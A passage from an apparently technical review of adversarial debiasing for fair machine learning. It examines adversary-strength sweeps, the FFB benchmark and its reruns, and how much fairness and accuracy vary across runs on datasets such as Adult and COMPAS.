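That run also overshot parity and reversed the bias in the data. The model predicted a high income for 26% of women and 13% of men. Both versions use the same schedule, network design and random seed. The surrounding software changed, and that was evidently enough to turn a 13-point gap favoring women into a 3-point gap favoring men, with almost the same accuracy.

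### Recent sweeps

The clearest case of an adversary that is too strong comes from a recommender system. In *When Popularity Fails*, Raj, Prateek and colleagues (2026) trained a model to suggest films, with adversaries trained to recover group attributes from its internal representations of users and films. They tested three strengths on MovieLens-1M, a dataset of about a million film ratings. The hit rate is the share of users whose next watched film appears among the top ten suggestions. A higher parity score is better.

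| λ | Training, as the paper rates it | Hit rate | Parity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | | 0.0792 | 0.415 |
| 0.001 | Stable | 0.0801 | 0.689 |
| 0.01 | Moderate | 0.0755 | 0.621 |
| 0.1 | Unstable | 0.0698 | 0.530 |

A very weak adversary helped a lot, but every further increase in its strength made both accuracy and fairness worse, whereas in the usual trade-off fairness improves as accuracy falls. Raj and colleagues plausibly attribute the decline to unstable training. However, the parity score compares film genres, while the adversary for users works on their demographic attributes, so strengthening that adversary need not improve the score.

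Raj and colleagues add that a strength of 0.001 needs no recalibration for a new dataset beyond ordinary tuning. Their sweep covers only one dataset, so it gives little support for this claim. Since 0.001 is the lowest strength they tried, an even weaker adversary might have done better.

A hate-speech classifier behaved differently. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) trained a language model to classify posts as hateful, offensive or normal. It measured the fairness of the model's explanations by how closely the words that drove a prediction matched the words human annotators marked, and how much this match varied with the group a post was about.

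| λ | Accuracy | Explanation gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.6% | 0.052 |
| 0.1 | 76.1% | 0.048 |
| 0.3 | 76.2% | 0.037 |
| 0.5 | 76.3% | 0.030 |
| 1.0 | 75.8% | 0.024 |

The gap halves as the strength rises from 0.1 to 1.0, while accuracy barely moves, and the paper calls the curve "smooth rather than brittle". This is the best recent evidence that the strength setting can control the gap gradually. However, the paper gives only one figure per setting, and its results for the F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) are inconsistent. Over this range, F1 falls from 0.737 to 0.733 in the main table but from 0.745 to 0.733 in the appendix.

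In their study of knowledge tracing, Dang and colleagues describe their sweep of adversary strengths as "a cliff, not a curve", because AKT's accuracy collapsed on the Open University data when the strength went from 0.3 to 1. On the larger Eedi dataset, the same architecture at a strength of 1 only dropped from 0.807 to 0.800 AUC. The effect of that strength therefore depended on the data, since the method was otherwise unchanged.

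*FairEnc* (2026), a system that detects glaucoma, was fairest with an adversarial weight of 1, which also gave its second-best AUC. That weight is a thousand times the best value for the recommender. Most of these sweeps try only three or four values, whereas the FFB benchmark used 13,110 runs to test how well such settings control fairness.

### Why a good value does not transfer

The strength α weights the adversary's loss against the accuracy loss, so the right value depends on the scale of both. If an engineer sums the accuracy loss over a batch of 128 people instead of averaging it, but still averages the adversary's loss, α has to be 128 times larger to have the same effect.

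Using different kinds of loss makes this harder to correct. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) trained a network to score job applicants, with mean absolute error for the scores and cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss used throughout this report, for the adversary. The gradient of an absolute error has the same size whether the error is large or small, but the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as the adversary's guesses improve, so the balance between the two changes during training even when λ stays fixed.

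Where λ enters the code also matters. Some programs apply it only to the reversed gradient, so the adversary learns at full speed. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, like Raj and colleagues, multiply the adversary's whole loss by λ. With plain gradient descent, a λ of 0.001 would make the adversary learn a thousand times more slowly, which could cause the lag described in the previous section. Adam, which Raj and colleagues used, mostly cancels the slowdown.

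Published search ranges reflect these differences in units. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) searched weights from 0.001 to 0.1 for an adversarial loss and from 0.1 to 1,000,000 for a penalty on a statistical distance between groups. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out that comparing such numbers across algorithms is uninformative.

**The dataset.** Even with identical losses, the right strength depends on how predictable the labels are. In the two-number model from the previous section, the plain penalty leaves a gap of

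w* = ab·w₀ / (ab + α)

so α = ab halves the gap and α = 9ab cuts it to a tenth. A rough calculation shows what ab stands for in real data. Suppose that the predictor's probabilities are accurate, that it can shift each group's scores separately, and that the groups differ only slightly. Let V be the variance of the scores and E the average of ŷ(1 − ŷ), which is the variance in the labels that the scores leave unexplained. Under cross-entropy, the accuracy cost of closing the gap is proportional to 1/E, and the adversary's advantage from a given gap is proportional to 1/V. This gives

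ab = V/E = R² / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the labels' variance that the predictor explains.

| R² | α that halves the gap | α that cuts it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 9 |
| 80% | 4 | 36 |

A weak adversary is enough when labels are hard to predict, because all the scores are close to the average and even a small difference between groups is easy to detect. Labels that are easy to predict require a stronger adversary. The scores are spread widely, which makes the same difference harder to detect, and changing confident predictions reduces accuracy more. The relative size of the groups does not affect the strength needed, because a smaller group provides less signal to the adversary but adjusting its scores also reduces accuracy less.

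**Architecture.** A better network explains more of the variance, so by this calculation it needs a stronger adversary. The size of the adversary's gradient also depends on which layer it reads and how the network scales that layer's values. Theory doesn't predict which architecture will break, and Dang and colleagues learned that AKT was the fragile one only by trying it.

**Training length** matters most under the 2018 update. In the earlier two-weight example, the projected rule multiplies the gap by 1 − ηα at every step, so the result depends on the number of steps as much as on α. With AIF360's default α of 0.1, batches of 128, 50 passes and a constant learning rate of 0.001, Adult's 15,000 steps would leave 22% of the original gap. COMPAS has about a seventh as many people, so the same settings would give only about 2,250 steps and leave 80% of the gap. A researcher might conclude that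 the method fails on COMPAS, when the run was too short.

### Choosing by measurement

Since no value carries over, researchers usually search again for every dataset. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) did so for every method it compared, also varying the optimizer and learning rate, and used more than 10,000 hours of GPU time. *Towards Responsible AI* tuned each method by hand and kept the same values on all its datasets, which needs less computation. On COMPAS, its adversarial method, LAFTR, had parity gaps of 17 points for sex and 13 for race, against 16 and 14 for the untreated model. Two of the non-adversarial methods brought both gaps down to 12 points or less. Results from a single shared setting can't show whether LAFTR is a poor method for COMPAS or had the wrong strength.

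Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys automated the search. Their program tries 50 combinations of λ, learning rate, network size and other settings, and rates each by its error plus a weighted measure of how far apart men's and women's scores are. It repeats this for a range of weights from 0 to 5. It then takes the best combination for each weight, discards any whose error is more than a set percentage above that of the model chosen for accuracy alone, and keeps the fairest of the rest. The limit was 30% for original biographies and 10% for biographies without explicit signs of gender. With this method, an employer could discuss how much error to accept instead of choosing an uninterpretable value of λ.

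Another option is to adjust λ during training. In *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague (2025) say that finding a fixed λ takes extensive manual tuning. They train a classifier for university admissions and measure the ratio between the two groups' acceptance rates after each pass through the data. They raise λ in proportion to the shortfall if the ratio is below the target, and lower it if the ratio is above. With a target of 0.8 and a measured ratio of 0.6, the relative shortfall is 0.25, so an adjustment rate of 0.1 would raise λ by 0.025.

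The user now has to choose a target and an adjustment rate, but at least the target has a plain meaning. The rule keeps λ between 0.1 and 1. By the calculation above, a λ of 1 at most halves the gap of a predictor that explains half the variance in the labels, so on some datasets λ would reach 1 with the predictor still far from the target.

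## The FFB benchmark: scattered results and unstable fairness curves

Han, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained 45,079 models for the Fair Fairness Benchmark (*FFB*), first posted in June 2023, to compare fairness methods that act during training. This took 14,428 hours of GPU time. They went much further than the sweeps in the previous section, testing adversarial debiasing at 14 strengths on ten datasets and repeating every run. They concluded that adversarial debiasing is unstable and hard to control. The evidence is fairly strong, but it concerns gradient reversal, not the 2018 update.

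### How the benchmark works

Han and colleagues wanted a common test because earlier results were not comparable. In five papers they reviewed, the reported accuracy on Adult ranged from about 68% to 85%, partly because each paper prepared the data differently. The benchmark prepares every tabular dataset the same way. It standardizes numerical features, turns each category into its own yes/no column, and splits the data at random into training and test sets.

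Five of the ten tabular datasets are Adult, COMPAS, KDDCensus (a larger census dataset), German (1,000 credit applicants) and Bank (41,188 clients of a Portuguese bank). The other five are tasks that Ding and colleagues built from the American Community Survey, such as predicting income or travel time to work. The benchmark also has four tasks on photographs of faces, and a later version added online comments, but Han and colleagues report adversarial results only for the tabular datasets.

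| Name in the benchmark | Addition to ordinary training | Strengths tried |
|---|---|---|
| DiffDP | Penalty on a smooth version of the parity gap | 14, from 0.2 to 4 |
| PRemover | Penalty on the mutual information between predictions and group | 15, from 0.05 to 1 |
| HSIC | Penalty on another measure of statistical dependence | 15, from 50 to 1,000 |
| AdvDebias | Adversary that reads the predictions | 14, from 0.2 to 4 |
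| LAFTR | Adversary that reads a hidden layer, plus a loss for failing to reconstruct the input | 10, from 0.1 to 5 |

Two variants of DiffDP aim at equalized odds and equality of opportunity instead.

The paper doesn't state how many runs each setting received, but the totals imply ten. The tables list 19 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. Ten runs per combination for the untreated model and for each of the 68 strengths in the table make 13,110 runs, exactly the number behind the benchmark's plots of strength against fairness. The project's code repository, *fair fairness benchmark*, lists 2,660 adversarial runs, or 190 at each of 14 strengths. That is a lot of data on one method, but only 6% of the headline total.

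### Some datasets are too noisy to test anything

Before comparing methods, Han and colleagues measured the untreated model ten times on each dataset, with a different data split and random seed each time. They report averages and standard deviations over the ten runs.

| Dataset | People | Protected attribute | Accuracy (%) | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 | Sex | 85.4 ± 0.3 | 16.7 ± 0.7 |
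| Survey, income | 195,665 | Sex | 82.3 ± 0.1 | 9.1 ± 0.3 |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | Race | 67.1 ± 1.1 | 16.8 ± 3.5 |
| Bank | 41,188 | Age | 91.2 ± 0.6 | 10.9 ± 4.3 |
| German | 1,000 | Sex | 75.4 ± 2.0 | 7.4 ± 4.4 |
| German | 1,000 | Age | 75.2 ± 2.2 | 12.2 ± 6.0 |
| Survey, mobility | 80,329 | Sex | 76.8 ± 0.3 | 0.2 ± 0.2 |

Much of the variation on German is probably sampling noise. If a fifth of the applicants go into the test set (the paper doesn't give the share), it contains about 200 people, with only 62 in the smaller group. A fair model that approved 75% of both groups would still show an average gap of about 5 points, with a standard deviation of about 4, purely because of who landed in the test set. The measured gap of 7.4 ± 4.4 is hard to distinguish from that. Repeating the experiment doesn't help much, because the gap is an absolute value, so chance gaps in favour of men and of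 women can't cancel out.

The same calculation for Adult gives a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, which is what Han and colleagues observed. Bank is noisy despite its size because only about one client in 39 belongs to the smaller age group.

Equalized odds is even noisier because it splits each group again by true label. Without debiasing, the equalized odds gap by sex was 14.2 ± 3.1 points on Adult and 14.5 ± 11.6 points on German.

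Han and colleagues advise against using seven of the 19 combinations because the untreated model shows almost no bias, and they flag three more, on German and Bank, because the bias varies too much. A researcher who tests a debiasing method on any of those ten may be measuring noise.

### Points without a curve

The benchmark's main plots show fairness on the horizontal axis and accuracy (or AUC) on the vertical axis. To combine datasets, Han and colleagues divide each score by the untreated model's score on the same data. The untreated model is therefore at (1, 1), and a model with half its parity gap and 98% of its accuracy is at (0.5, 0.98). If a method works as intended, its points should form a curve that starts near (1, 1) and bends down to the left as the gap closes and accuracy falls.

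HSIC came closest to this on the tabular data, greatly reducing the gap with little loss of accuracy. The points for adversarial debiasing were "scattered randomly across the figures", with no consistent trade-off. The plots draw on 27,568 runs, though many of these are on images and fewer than a tenth use adversarial debiasing.

This is a judgement by eye. The paper gives no correlation or other measure of the scatter, so readers can't tell from it how much worse adversarial debiasing was than the next method.

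The scaling is also a problem. On the mobility task, the untreated gap by sex is 0.18 points, so a treated model with a gap of 0.72 points gets a score of 4. On Adult, a score of 4 would mean a gap of 67 points, so a trivial gap and a severe one can look the same on the plot. The tabular plots include the mobility task, two other survey tasks with very small gaps, and the German and Bank datasets, all of which Han and colleagues warn against elsewhere in the paper.

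Bad scaling can't fully explain this, however, because the other methods' scores were divided in the same way and still formed curves. Adversarial debiasing also looks unstable even on Adult by itself, where the untreated gap is large and steady.

### Turning up the strength

A second set of plots shows the parity gap over the 150 steps of training, with darker lines for greater strength. For most methods the darker lines are lower, so a user can shrink the gap by raising the strength. Han and colleagues describe adversarial debiasing as an exception and call it "hard to control".

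FFB doesn't print the values behind these plots, but the axes give a rough idea of their range. The table shows the highest value marked on each gap axis and, for Adult, the lowest value marked on the accuracy axis.

| Method | Gap relative to untreated, all tables | Gap on Adult (points) | Accuracy on Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | | 20 | 75% |
| DiffDP | 1.0 | 15 | 75% |
| PRemover | 0.5 | 2 | 75% |
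| HSIC | 0.5 | 4 | 75% |
| LAFTR | 0.5 | 20 | 75% |
| AdvDebias | 4 | 40 | 60% |

Each axis has to include the worst point on any curve, so its limits show extremes rather than typical results. Even so, at some point in training on Adult, adversarial debiasing had a parity gap roughly twice the untreated model's final gap. Its accuracy also dropped well below the roughly 75% of a collapsed model, so these runs were failing in some way other than collapse.

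The swings seem to have shrunk by the end. In a separate plot of accuracy against the gap on Adult, which covers all methods, the gap axis is marked only up to 20 points and the accuracy axis only down to 77.5%.

The lack of control is surprising because, in theory, gradient reversal follows the plain penalty, whose resting point depends on strength. In the two-number model with a = b = 1, a strength of 0.2 would leave 83% of the original gap and a strength of 4 would leave 20%. Differences that large should be visible in ten runs on Adult. If they weren't, many runs probably never settled at their resting points.

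The benchmark's design made this more likely by using the same learning rate for every method and every strength, even though a stronger adversary needs smaller steps. A penalty such as DiffDP also needs smaller steps at higher strengths, but it has no second model that can lag behind and set off oscillation. The benchmark therefore shows how adversarial debiasing behaves at one shared learning rate, which may not suit it.

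Other methods can be hard to control too. Han and colleagues tested only DiffDP, PRemover and HSIC on the online comments. Changing their strength had no effect on the parity gap, but it did affect the ratio between the two groups' rates of positive predictions.

### Fairness curves and the odd case of LAFTR

The benchmark also plots accuracy and fairness during training, with bands showing the spread between runs. The bands are much wider for fairness than for accuracy. This holds for every method and for the untreated model, so an adversary can't be the only cause of the instability.

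The parity gap varies more than accuracy partly for statistical reasons. Accuracy is an average over the whole test set, while the parity gap is the difference between two averages over smaller groups, each of which adds error. Without any debiasing, the standard deviation on COMPAS by race is 1.1 points for accuracy and 3.5 for the parity gap.

Adversarial debiasing still stands out in the plots for tabular data. Its gap axis goes up to 20 points, compared with 10 for the untreated model, DiffDP, PRemover and LAFTR, and 5 for HSIC. Its accuracy axis goes down to 40%, as does PRemover's, while the others stop at 60%.

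However, LAFTR has the steadiest fairness curves in the benchmark, and it also trains against an adversary, which is a good reason not to blame the instability on adversaries in general. Han and colleagues did blame them in the 2023 version, whose list of takeaways says that "adversarial debiasing methods" are unstable and that fairness constraints may be more promising. The published version drops this item from its opening list but still uses the plural "methods" in its results.

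It is unclear why LAFTR was steadier. Its network also has to reconstruct the input from the hidden layer, and this extra loss may limit how much the adversary can change that layer. In the two-number model, a stronger pull toward a fixed point damps oscillation in a similar way. LAFTR's adversary may also have had little effect, since a model that hardly changes will have smooth curves. On Adult, the gap axis in LAFTR's plot goes as high as the one in the untreated model's plot. Testing LAFTR without the reconstruction loss would help decide between these explanations, but the benchmark doesn't include that version.

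### Which method did the benchmark test?

The label AdvDebias covers five papers, including those by Zhang and colleagues, Beutel and colleagues, and Edwards and Storkey. The methods differ in the input the adversary receives, and only Zhang's update has the projection term.

The benchmark's adversary takes the predictions as input, as in the 2018 paper, but the benchmark uses gradient reversal without the projection. According to a footnote, all the adversarial methods use gradient reversal "for better training stability". The benchmark paper reports no comparison with any other update, so it is unclear what gradient reversal was more stable than.

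So the benchmark's results are not direct evidence about the 2018 rule, or about the versions in AIF360 and Fairlearn that include the projection. Those could do better or worse, since the projection makes oscillation harder to damp in the two-number model, but Celis and Keswani got fairer results with it. Comparing them would require running both updates on the same data with separately tuned learning rates, and the benchmark's code would be convenient for this.

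### When to stop training

Fairness fluctuates during training, so a run's fairness score can depend on when it stops. Han and colleagues recommend cutting the learning rate in stages and stopping once it falls below 0.00001. They report that this gives stable fairness results.

The paper describes the learning rate schedule in two incompatible ways. In its table of settings, the rate starts at 0.01 and is divided by ten every 50 steps, reaching 0.00001 at step 150, when every run ends. Elsewhere in the appendix, the rate starts at 0.001 and is halved every 50 steps, so it would take 350 steps to fall that low. The first description is therefore probably right, which would make the stopping rule the same as training for a fixed 150 steps. The benchmark never compares this rule with another.

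The advice is sound because smaller steps reduce both oscillation and the effect of batch noise, so a final score depends less on whether the run happened to stop at a good point.

But small steps also flatten the curves even if a run hasn't settled, as AIF360's decaying rate does. With Adam, the weights can move only about a hundredth as far in the last 50 steps as in the first 50. A run that was still far from its resting point would nearly stop there, and a run with another seed could stop somewhere else. The rule is sensible for a single run, but it's still necessary to compare several seeds.

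### Reruns and criticism

Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) make the most direct criticism in *Different Horses for Different Courses*. They object that Han's team used only one combination of batch size, learning rate and network for each dataset, and that pooling datasets hides differences between them. They reran the benchmark's code with seven combinations per dataset and three strengths per method.

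The ranking of methods changed with the settings. HSIC was best on Adult at the original settings, but PRemover and DiffDP matched or beat it at others. HSIC was also not clearly the best on COMPAS or German. Ganesh and colleagues suggest this is because HSIC compares people within a batch, and these small datasets use small batches.

Adversarial debiasing did best on Adult with batches of 4,096 and a learning rate of 0.1. AdvDebias and LAFTR gave good fairness scores there, while most of the methods that had done well elsewhere failed to converge. This is surprising because, in theory, a high learning rate should hurt adversarial training more than most other methods. The models may have collapsed, but the paper doesn't report the accuracy of these runs, so the result is hard to count in the method's favour.

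Ganesh and colleagues conclude that most methods are competitive once tuned, but they offer little evidence that this holds for adversarial debiasing. On Adult, they single out DiffDP, PRemover and HSIC after tuning. All seven methods were competitive on German, but that dataset is too noisy to distinguish between them.

LAFTR did poorly on most datasets in these reruns but surprisingly well on COMPAS. Ganesh and colleagues think it performs poorly with many input columns, and they describe COMPAS as having the fewest. The benchmark's summary contradicts this, listing 405 columns for COMPAS, 101 for Adult and 58 for German. The summary has errors elsewhere (it lists age as the protected attribute for COMPAS, while the results are for sex and race), so either source could be wrong.

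The reruns also give the clearest numbers on instability. Ganesh and colleagues took models of similar accuracy and counted the people whose predictions differed between models.

| Dataset | Untreated | DiffDP | HSIC | LAFTR | AdvDebias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 17% | 30% | 28% | 32% | 47% |
| Bank | 15% | 16% | 17% | 19% | 26% |
| German | 55% | 57% | 55% | 59% | 87% |
| Survey, income | 26% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 49% |
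| Survey, mobility | 26% | 29% | 31% | 38% | 61% |

On Adult, nearly half the people could get a different prediction depending on which adversarial model an employer or lender trained. AdvDebias had the highest share of such people of any method on six of the ten datasets. Some of this variation may be intended, because the models being compared can differ in debiasing strength as well as random seed. But the same is true of the other debiasing methods, and most of them changed fewer predictions. An average parity gap can completely hide this instability, since two models may have the same gap and approve different people.

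*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) reused the benchmark's LAFTR code but did not include AdvDebias. Its results cast some doubt on how stable LAFTR is. On a survey task about public health coverage, the untreated model had an AUC of 81.2%, and LAFTR had 80.8% when the fairness requirement compared only two groups. Under one limit that covered sex, age and race at once, LAFTR fell to 74.6% with a standard error of 1.6 points over five runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.6 points between runs. PRemover and two newer penalty methods scored between 79.2% and 81.2%, with standard errors of 0.1 points or less.

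Defrance and colleagues also question judging methods by accuracy. They used data on 856 school students that include both people's guesses about how each student would do and the actual results. As models trained on the guesses became fairer, their accuracy fell when measured against the guesses but rose when measured against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased guesses did worse on the actual results. Han and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy is a doubtful measure when the labels are biased, but their ranking of methods depends on accuracy.

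*Bias Begins with Data* (2025), which uses a newer collection of datasets, reports more favourable results for adversarial debiasing. The method tends to rank well among fairness methods, but its rank varies considerably between datasets, and its gains often come with a sharp loss of predictive performance. How much it improved equalized odds depended more on structural features of the table, such as the share of yes/no and whole-number columns, than on how easily a model could predict the protected attribute.

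## How results vary across runs and datasets in other studies

FFB tested adversarial debiasing at one shared learning rate and found that its results varied widely. Studies with other designs have found it anywhere from no better than no debiasing to as good as any competing method. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study varied and which runs it reported.

### Four sources of variation

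Two classifiers trained with the same method can differ for four reasons. The random seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing only the seed shows how erratic the training is. The data split determines who is in the training set and who is in the test set. A new split changes the measured gap even if training is stable, because the test set contains different people. The engineer can also choose different hyperparameters, such as the adversary's strength and the learning rate. A method may also suit one dataset better than another.

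Six studies vary the data, the training settings or both. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (December 2025) compares methods on ten splits of Adult. In *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning* (2020), Begley, Schwedes and colleagues trained the 2018 method on a grid of settings. In *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025), Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues reshuffled three datasets 50 times each. Celis and Keswani altered the labels in Adult, and Ganesh and colleagues reran FFB's code with new settings. *Bias Begins with Data* covers 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute.

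| Study | Seed and data split | Hyperparameters | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* | 10 splits | Tuned | Adult |
| Begley and colleagues | 5 runs per setting | A grid | Adult, COMPAS |
| Eberhard and colleagues | 50 seeds, 5 splits for each | Same for every seed | Adult, COMPAS, German |
| Celis and Keswani | Not the focus | Not the focus | Adult with altered labels |
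| Ganesh and colleagues | Several seeds | 7 settings, 3 strengths | Up to 10 |
| *Bias Begins with Data* | 5 seeds, each with its own split | One setting | 136 combinations |

Most of these studies change the seed and the data split together, so their results can't separate variation caused by unstable training from variation caused by the choice of test examples. Begley's team could have separated the two on Adult, which comes with a fixed test set, but their plots pool repeated runs of the same setting with runs at other settings.

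### A wide spread on Adult

The December 2025 comparison has the least favourable results for adversarial debiasing. It tests the method against a direct parity penalty, which adds the difference between the two groups' average scores to the loss. The table shows averages and standard deviations, with sex as the protected attribute. The last column is the difference between the shares of male and female high earners whom the model identifies correctly.

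| Method | Accuracy (%) | AUC (%) | Parity gap (points) | Equality-of-opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 85.6 ± 0.3 | 90.8 ± 0.2 | 16.5 ± 0.9 | 8.4 ± 3.2 |
| Direct parity penalty | 82.4 ± 0.4 | 86.9 ± 0.8 | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 20.2 ± 1.1 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.6 ± 1.3 | 83.1 ± 0.8 | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |

On average, the adversary left the parity gap unchanged and reduced accuracy by four points. The parity penalty nearly eliminated the gap and reduced accuracy less, but it more than doubled the equality-of-opportunity gap.

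The gap varies so much between runs that ten runs give only a rough estimate of its mean. The 95% confidence interval for the adversary's mean gap is about 11 to 22 points. On average, the method may therefore reduce the gap by a few points or widen it, but a mean gap near 1.3 points is very unlikely.

If the gaps follow a roughly normal distribution, about a third of runs fall outside the range from 9 to 24 points. The data splits can't explain that much variation, because the untreated model's gap varied by only 0.9 points across ten splits. Nearly all of the extra variation must come from the training.

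AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off, and its standard deviation across runs was only 0.8 points. The runs may therefore have ranked people about equally well but placed the scores differently around the cut-off of one half, which would change both the accuracy and the parity gap. The share of positive predictions in each run would test this, but the paper doesn't report it.

The two methods were tuned to a similar extent, with ten candidate strengths between 0.5 and 3.5 for the adversary and 11 between 0.5 and 4 for the penalty. The strengths were chosen by cross-validation on the training data, but the paper doesn't report whether the criterion was accuracy, fairness or a compromise between them. Selecting for accuracy alone could explain why the average gap was close to the untreated model's, but it fits poorly with the large loss of accuracy.

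The search did not include the learning rate. Every method started at 0.01 on the tabular data and followed FFB's schedule, with FFB's batch size on Adult. The comparison is therefore closer to a second test under FFB's conditions than to an independent one, and it does not show how the adversary would perform with a lower learning rate.

It is also unclear which adversarial method the experiment used. The paper credits Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer, who proposed a similar adversarial method in 2017, rather than Zhang and colleagues. The result is therefore at best indirect evidence about Zhang and colleagues' 2018 update, which includes a projection term.

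### The same accuracy, but not every time

Begley and colleagues tested the 2018 method with their own code. They varied the depth and width of both networks, the predictor's learning rate, the length of training, and whether the adversary took one or five steps for each predictor step. This gave 32 combinations on Adult and up to 288 on COMPAS. Within each combination, they varied the adversary's strength and ran every setting five times.

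They sorted the trained models into bins by parity gap and plotted the accuracies within each bin. Accuracy varied widely among models that were about equally fair. The 2018 method's best model in each bin was about as accurate as the best from two related adversarial methods, one of which Begley's team designed to be more stable. The 2018 method could therefore produce good models, but an engineer could also pick a plausible setting and get a much less accurate model with the same gap.

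The experiment produced many results with small parity gaps. On Adult, 1,182 results had a gap below 10 points, and 183 of these had a gap below 1 point. On COMPAS, 10,965 results had a gap below 10 points, and 2,892 of these had a gap below 1 point. These counts include any models that had collapsed, so they overstate how often the method produced a useful fair classifier.

The strongest evidence for the method comes from the same paper. Begley's team set several limits on the parity gap and reported the most accurate model within each one. They compared the 2018 method with two others. The reductions approach of Agarwal and colleagues turns the fairness requirement into a series of ordinary training problems. A post-processing method based on work by Feldman and colleagues adjusts the finished model's scores.

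| Largest parity gap allowed | Adult: 2018 method | Adult: reductions | Adult: post-processing | COMPAS: 2018 method | COMPAS: reductions | COMPAS: post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 84.65% | 84.71% | 84.69% | 75.19% | 74.05% | 74.81% |
| 2 points | 83.18% | 83.29% | 83.32% | 74.15% | 73.11% | 74.24% |
| 0.5 points | 83.15% | none found | 83.01% | 74.15% | 73.01% | 72.35% |

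On Adult, the best adversarial model with a gap of at most half a point was 83.15% accurate, slightly better than the post-processing method. The reductions approach produced no model within that limit. On COMPAS, the 2018 method was the most accurate of the three at the strictest limit.

The COMPAS lead is less certain than it looks. The test set has only about 1,056 people, so an accuracy of 74% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the measured parity gap has a standard error of about 3 points. That makes the test set far too small to check whether a model meets a half-point limit on the gap. Begley's team also chose the winning models by their test results, which favours models that happened to suit the people in that test set. Adult's test set is about 14 times as large, so its results are more reliable, and it is reasonable to conclude that the methods tied there.

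### Collapse at strict limits

The results differ for equalized odds. The next table again lists the most accurate model within each limit. The post-processing method here is Hardt and colleagues' method, which AIF360 supplies.

| Largest equalized-odds gap allowed | Adult: 2018 method | Adult: reductions | Adult: post-processing | COMPAS: 2018 method | COMPAS: reductions | COMPAS: post-processing |
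|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 85.1% | 85.3% | 82.8% | 74.6% | 75.2% | 71.3% |
| 2 points | 84.3% | 84.2% | 82.8% | 74.6% | 73.9% | 68.8% |
| 1 point | 75.4% | none found | 82.8% | 73.5% | 73.4% | none found |
| 0.5 points | 75.4% | none found | 82.8% | 53.1% | 73.4% | none found |

The accuracies of 75.4% on Adult and 53.1% on COMPAS match those of a model that gives everyone the most common label. Begley and colleagues describe this as the classifiers collapsing as the fairness limit tightens, which they attribute to the tension between the predictor and the adversary.

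But the limit is applied only after training, so the table shows that the collapsed models were the only ones to pass, not that the limit made them collapse. A useful model can easily fail by chance. Adult's test set has fewer than 600 high-earning women, so even a classifier with exactly equal true positive rates in the population would show a difference below 1 point only about one time in three. A classifier that gives everyone the same label always passes, because its rates are identical in any sample.

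The reductions approach also failed to produce a useful model within 1 point on Adult. Its entry is blank, which makes the approach look better than it should beside the adversarial method's entry, a collapsed model. On COMPAS, the weakness is more specific to the adversarial method, since the reductions approach kept 73.4% accuracy at the strictest limit.

In Celis and Keswani's runs, the 2018 method collapsed on three synthetic datasets, the three with the strongest correlation between income and sex. Collapses on all three suggest a cause in the data, whereas a single collapse could have been due to the random seed.

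Demographic parity must reduce accuracy somewhat when the groups' base rates differ so much. But the total collapse was avoidable, because Celis and Keswani's own method kept a high statistical rate across all of the synthetic datasets and lost little accuracy.

Models can also collapse without an adversary. The *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* paper proposes a penalty that compares the two groups' score distributions, with a bandwidth that determines how close two scores must be to count as similar. With a very small bandwidth, accuracy on Adult fell to 24.8%, the share of high earners in the data, so the model had evidently predicted a high income for nearly everyone. The paper calls it a nearly random classifier, but its AUC was still about 85%, so it ranked people well and might have been useful with a higher cut-off. Begley's tables don't give AUC, so some of the collapsed adversarial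 models may also have been usable with a different cut-off.

### Near-equal selection rates on three datasets

Eberhard and colleagues report much steadier results from a different kind of predictor. They used logistic regression as the adversary and boosted decision trees as the predictor, which build a model by adding many small trees in sequence. They searched for the strength that would equalize the two groups' rates of favourable predictions. They call this target equalized odds, but equal rates are demographic parity. They then trained the model 250 times on each dataset, with 50 seeds and five splits per seed.

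The selection ratio in the table is the protected group's rate of favourable predictions divided by the other group's, so 1 means the two rates are equal. A favourable prediction means good credit in the German dataset, high income in Adult and low risk of reoffending in COMPAS. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the average.

| | German | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, untreated | 70.6% | 80.4% | 66.3% |
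| Accuracy, adversarial | 69.8% | 78.0% | 65.9% |
| Selection ratio, untreated | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Selection ratio, adversarial | 1.003 ± 0.001 | 1.034 ± 0.023 | 1.000 ± 0.011 |
| Implied standard deviation for one model | 0.007 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

The COMPAS result is a clear success. The selection ratio rose from 0.70 to 1.00, at a cost of 0.4 points of accuracy.

The narrow intervals describe the average of many models, though, and that average becomes more precise with more runs even if individual models vary just as much. The last row converts the intervals to standard deviations for single models by multiplying each half-width by √250 / 1.96, or about 8, assuming that each interval is based on all 250 models. On Adult, ±0.023 becomes a standard deviation of 0.19. If the ratios are roughly normal, nearly a quarter of single models would fall outside the range from 0.8 to 1.25.

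Averaging a ratio can also hide errors in opposite directions. A model with a ratio of 0.8 favours men and one with a ratio of 1.2 favours women, but their average is 1, which is parity. With the implied spread on Adult, models would miss parity by about 0.15 on average, in either direction. The December 2025 figure of 16.3 points averages absolute gaps, so opposite errors can't cancel out.

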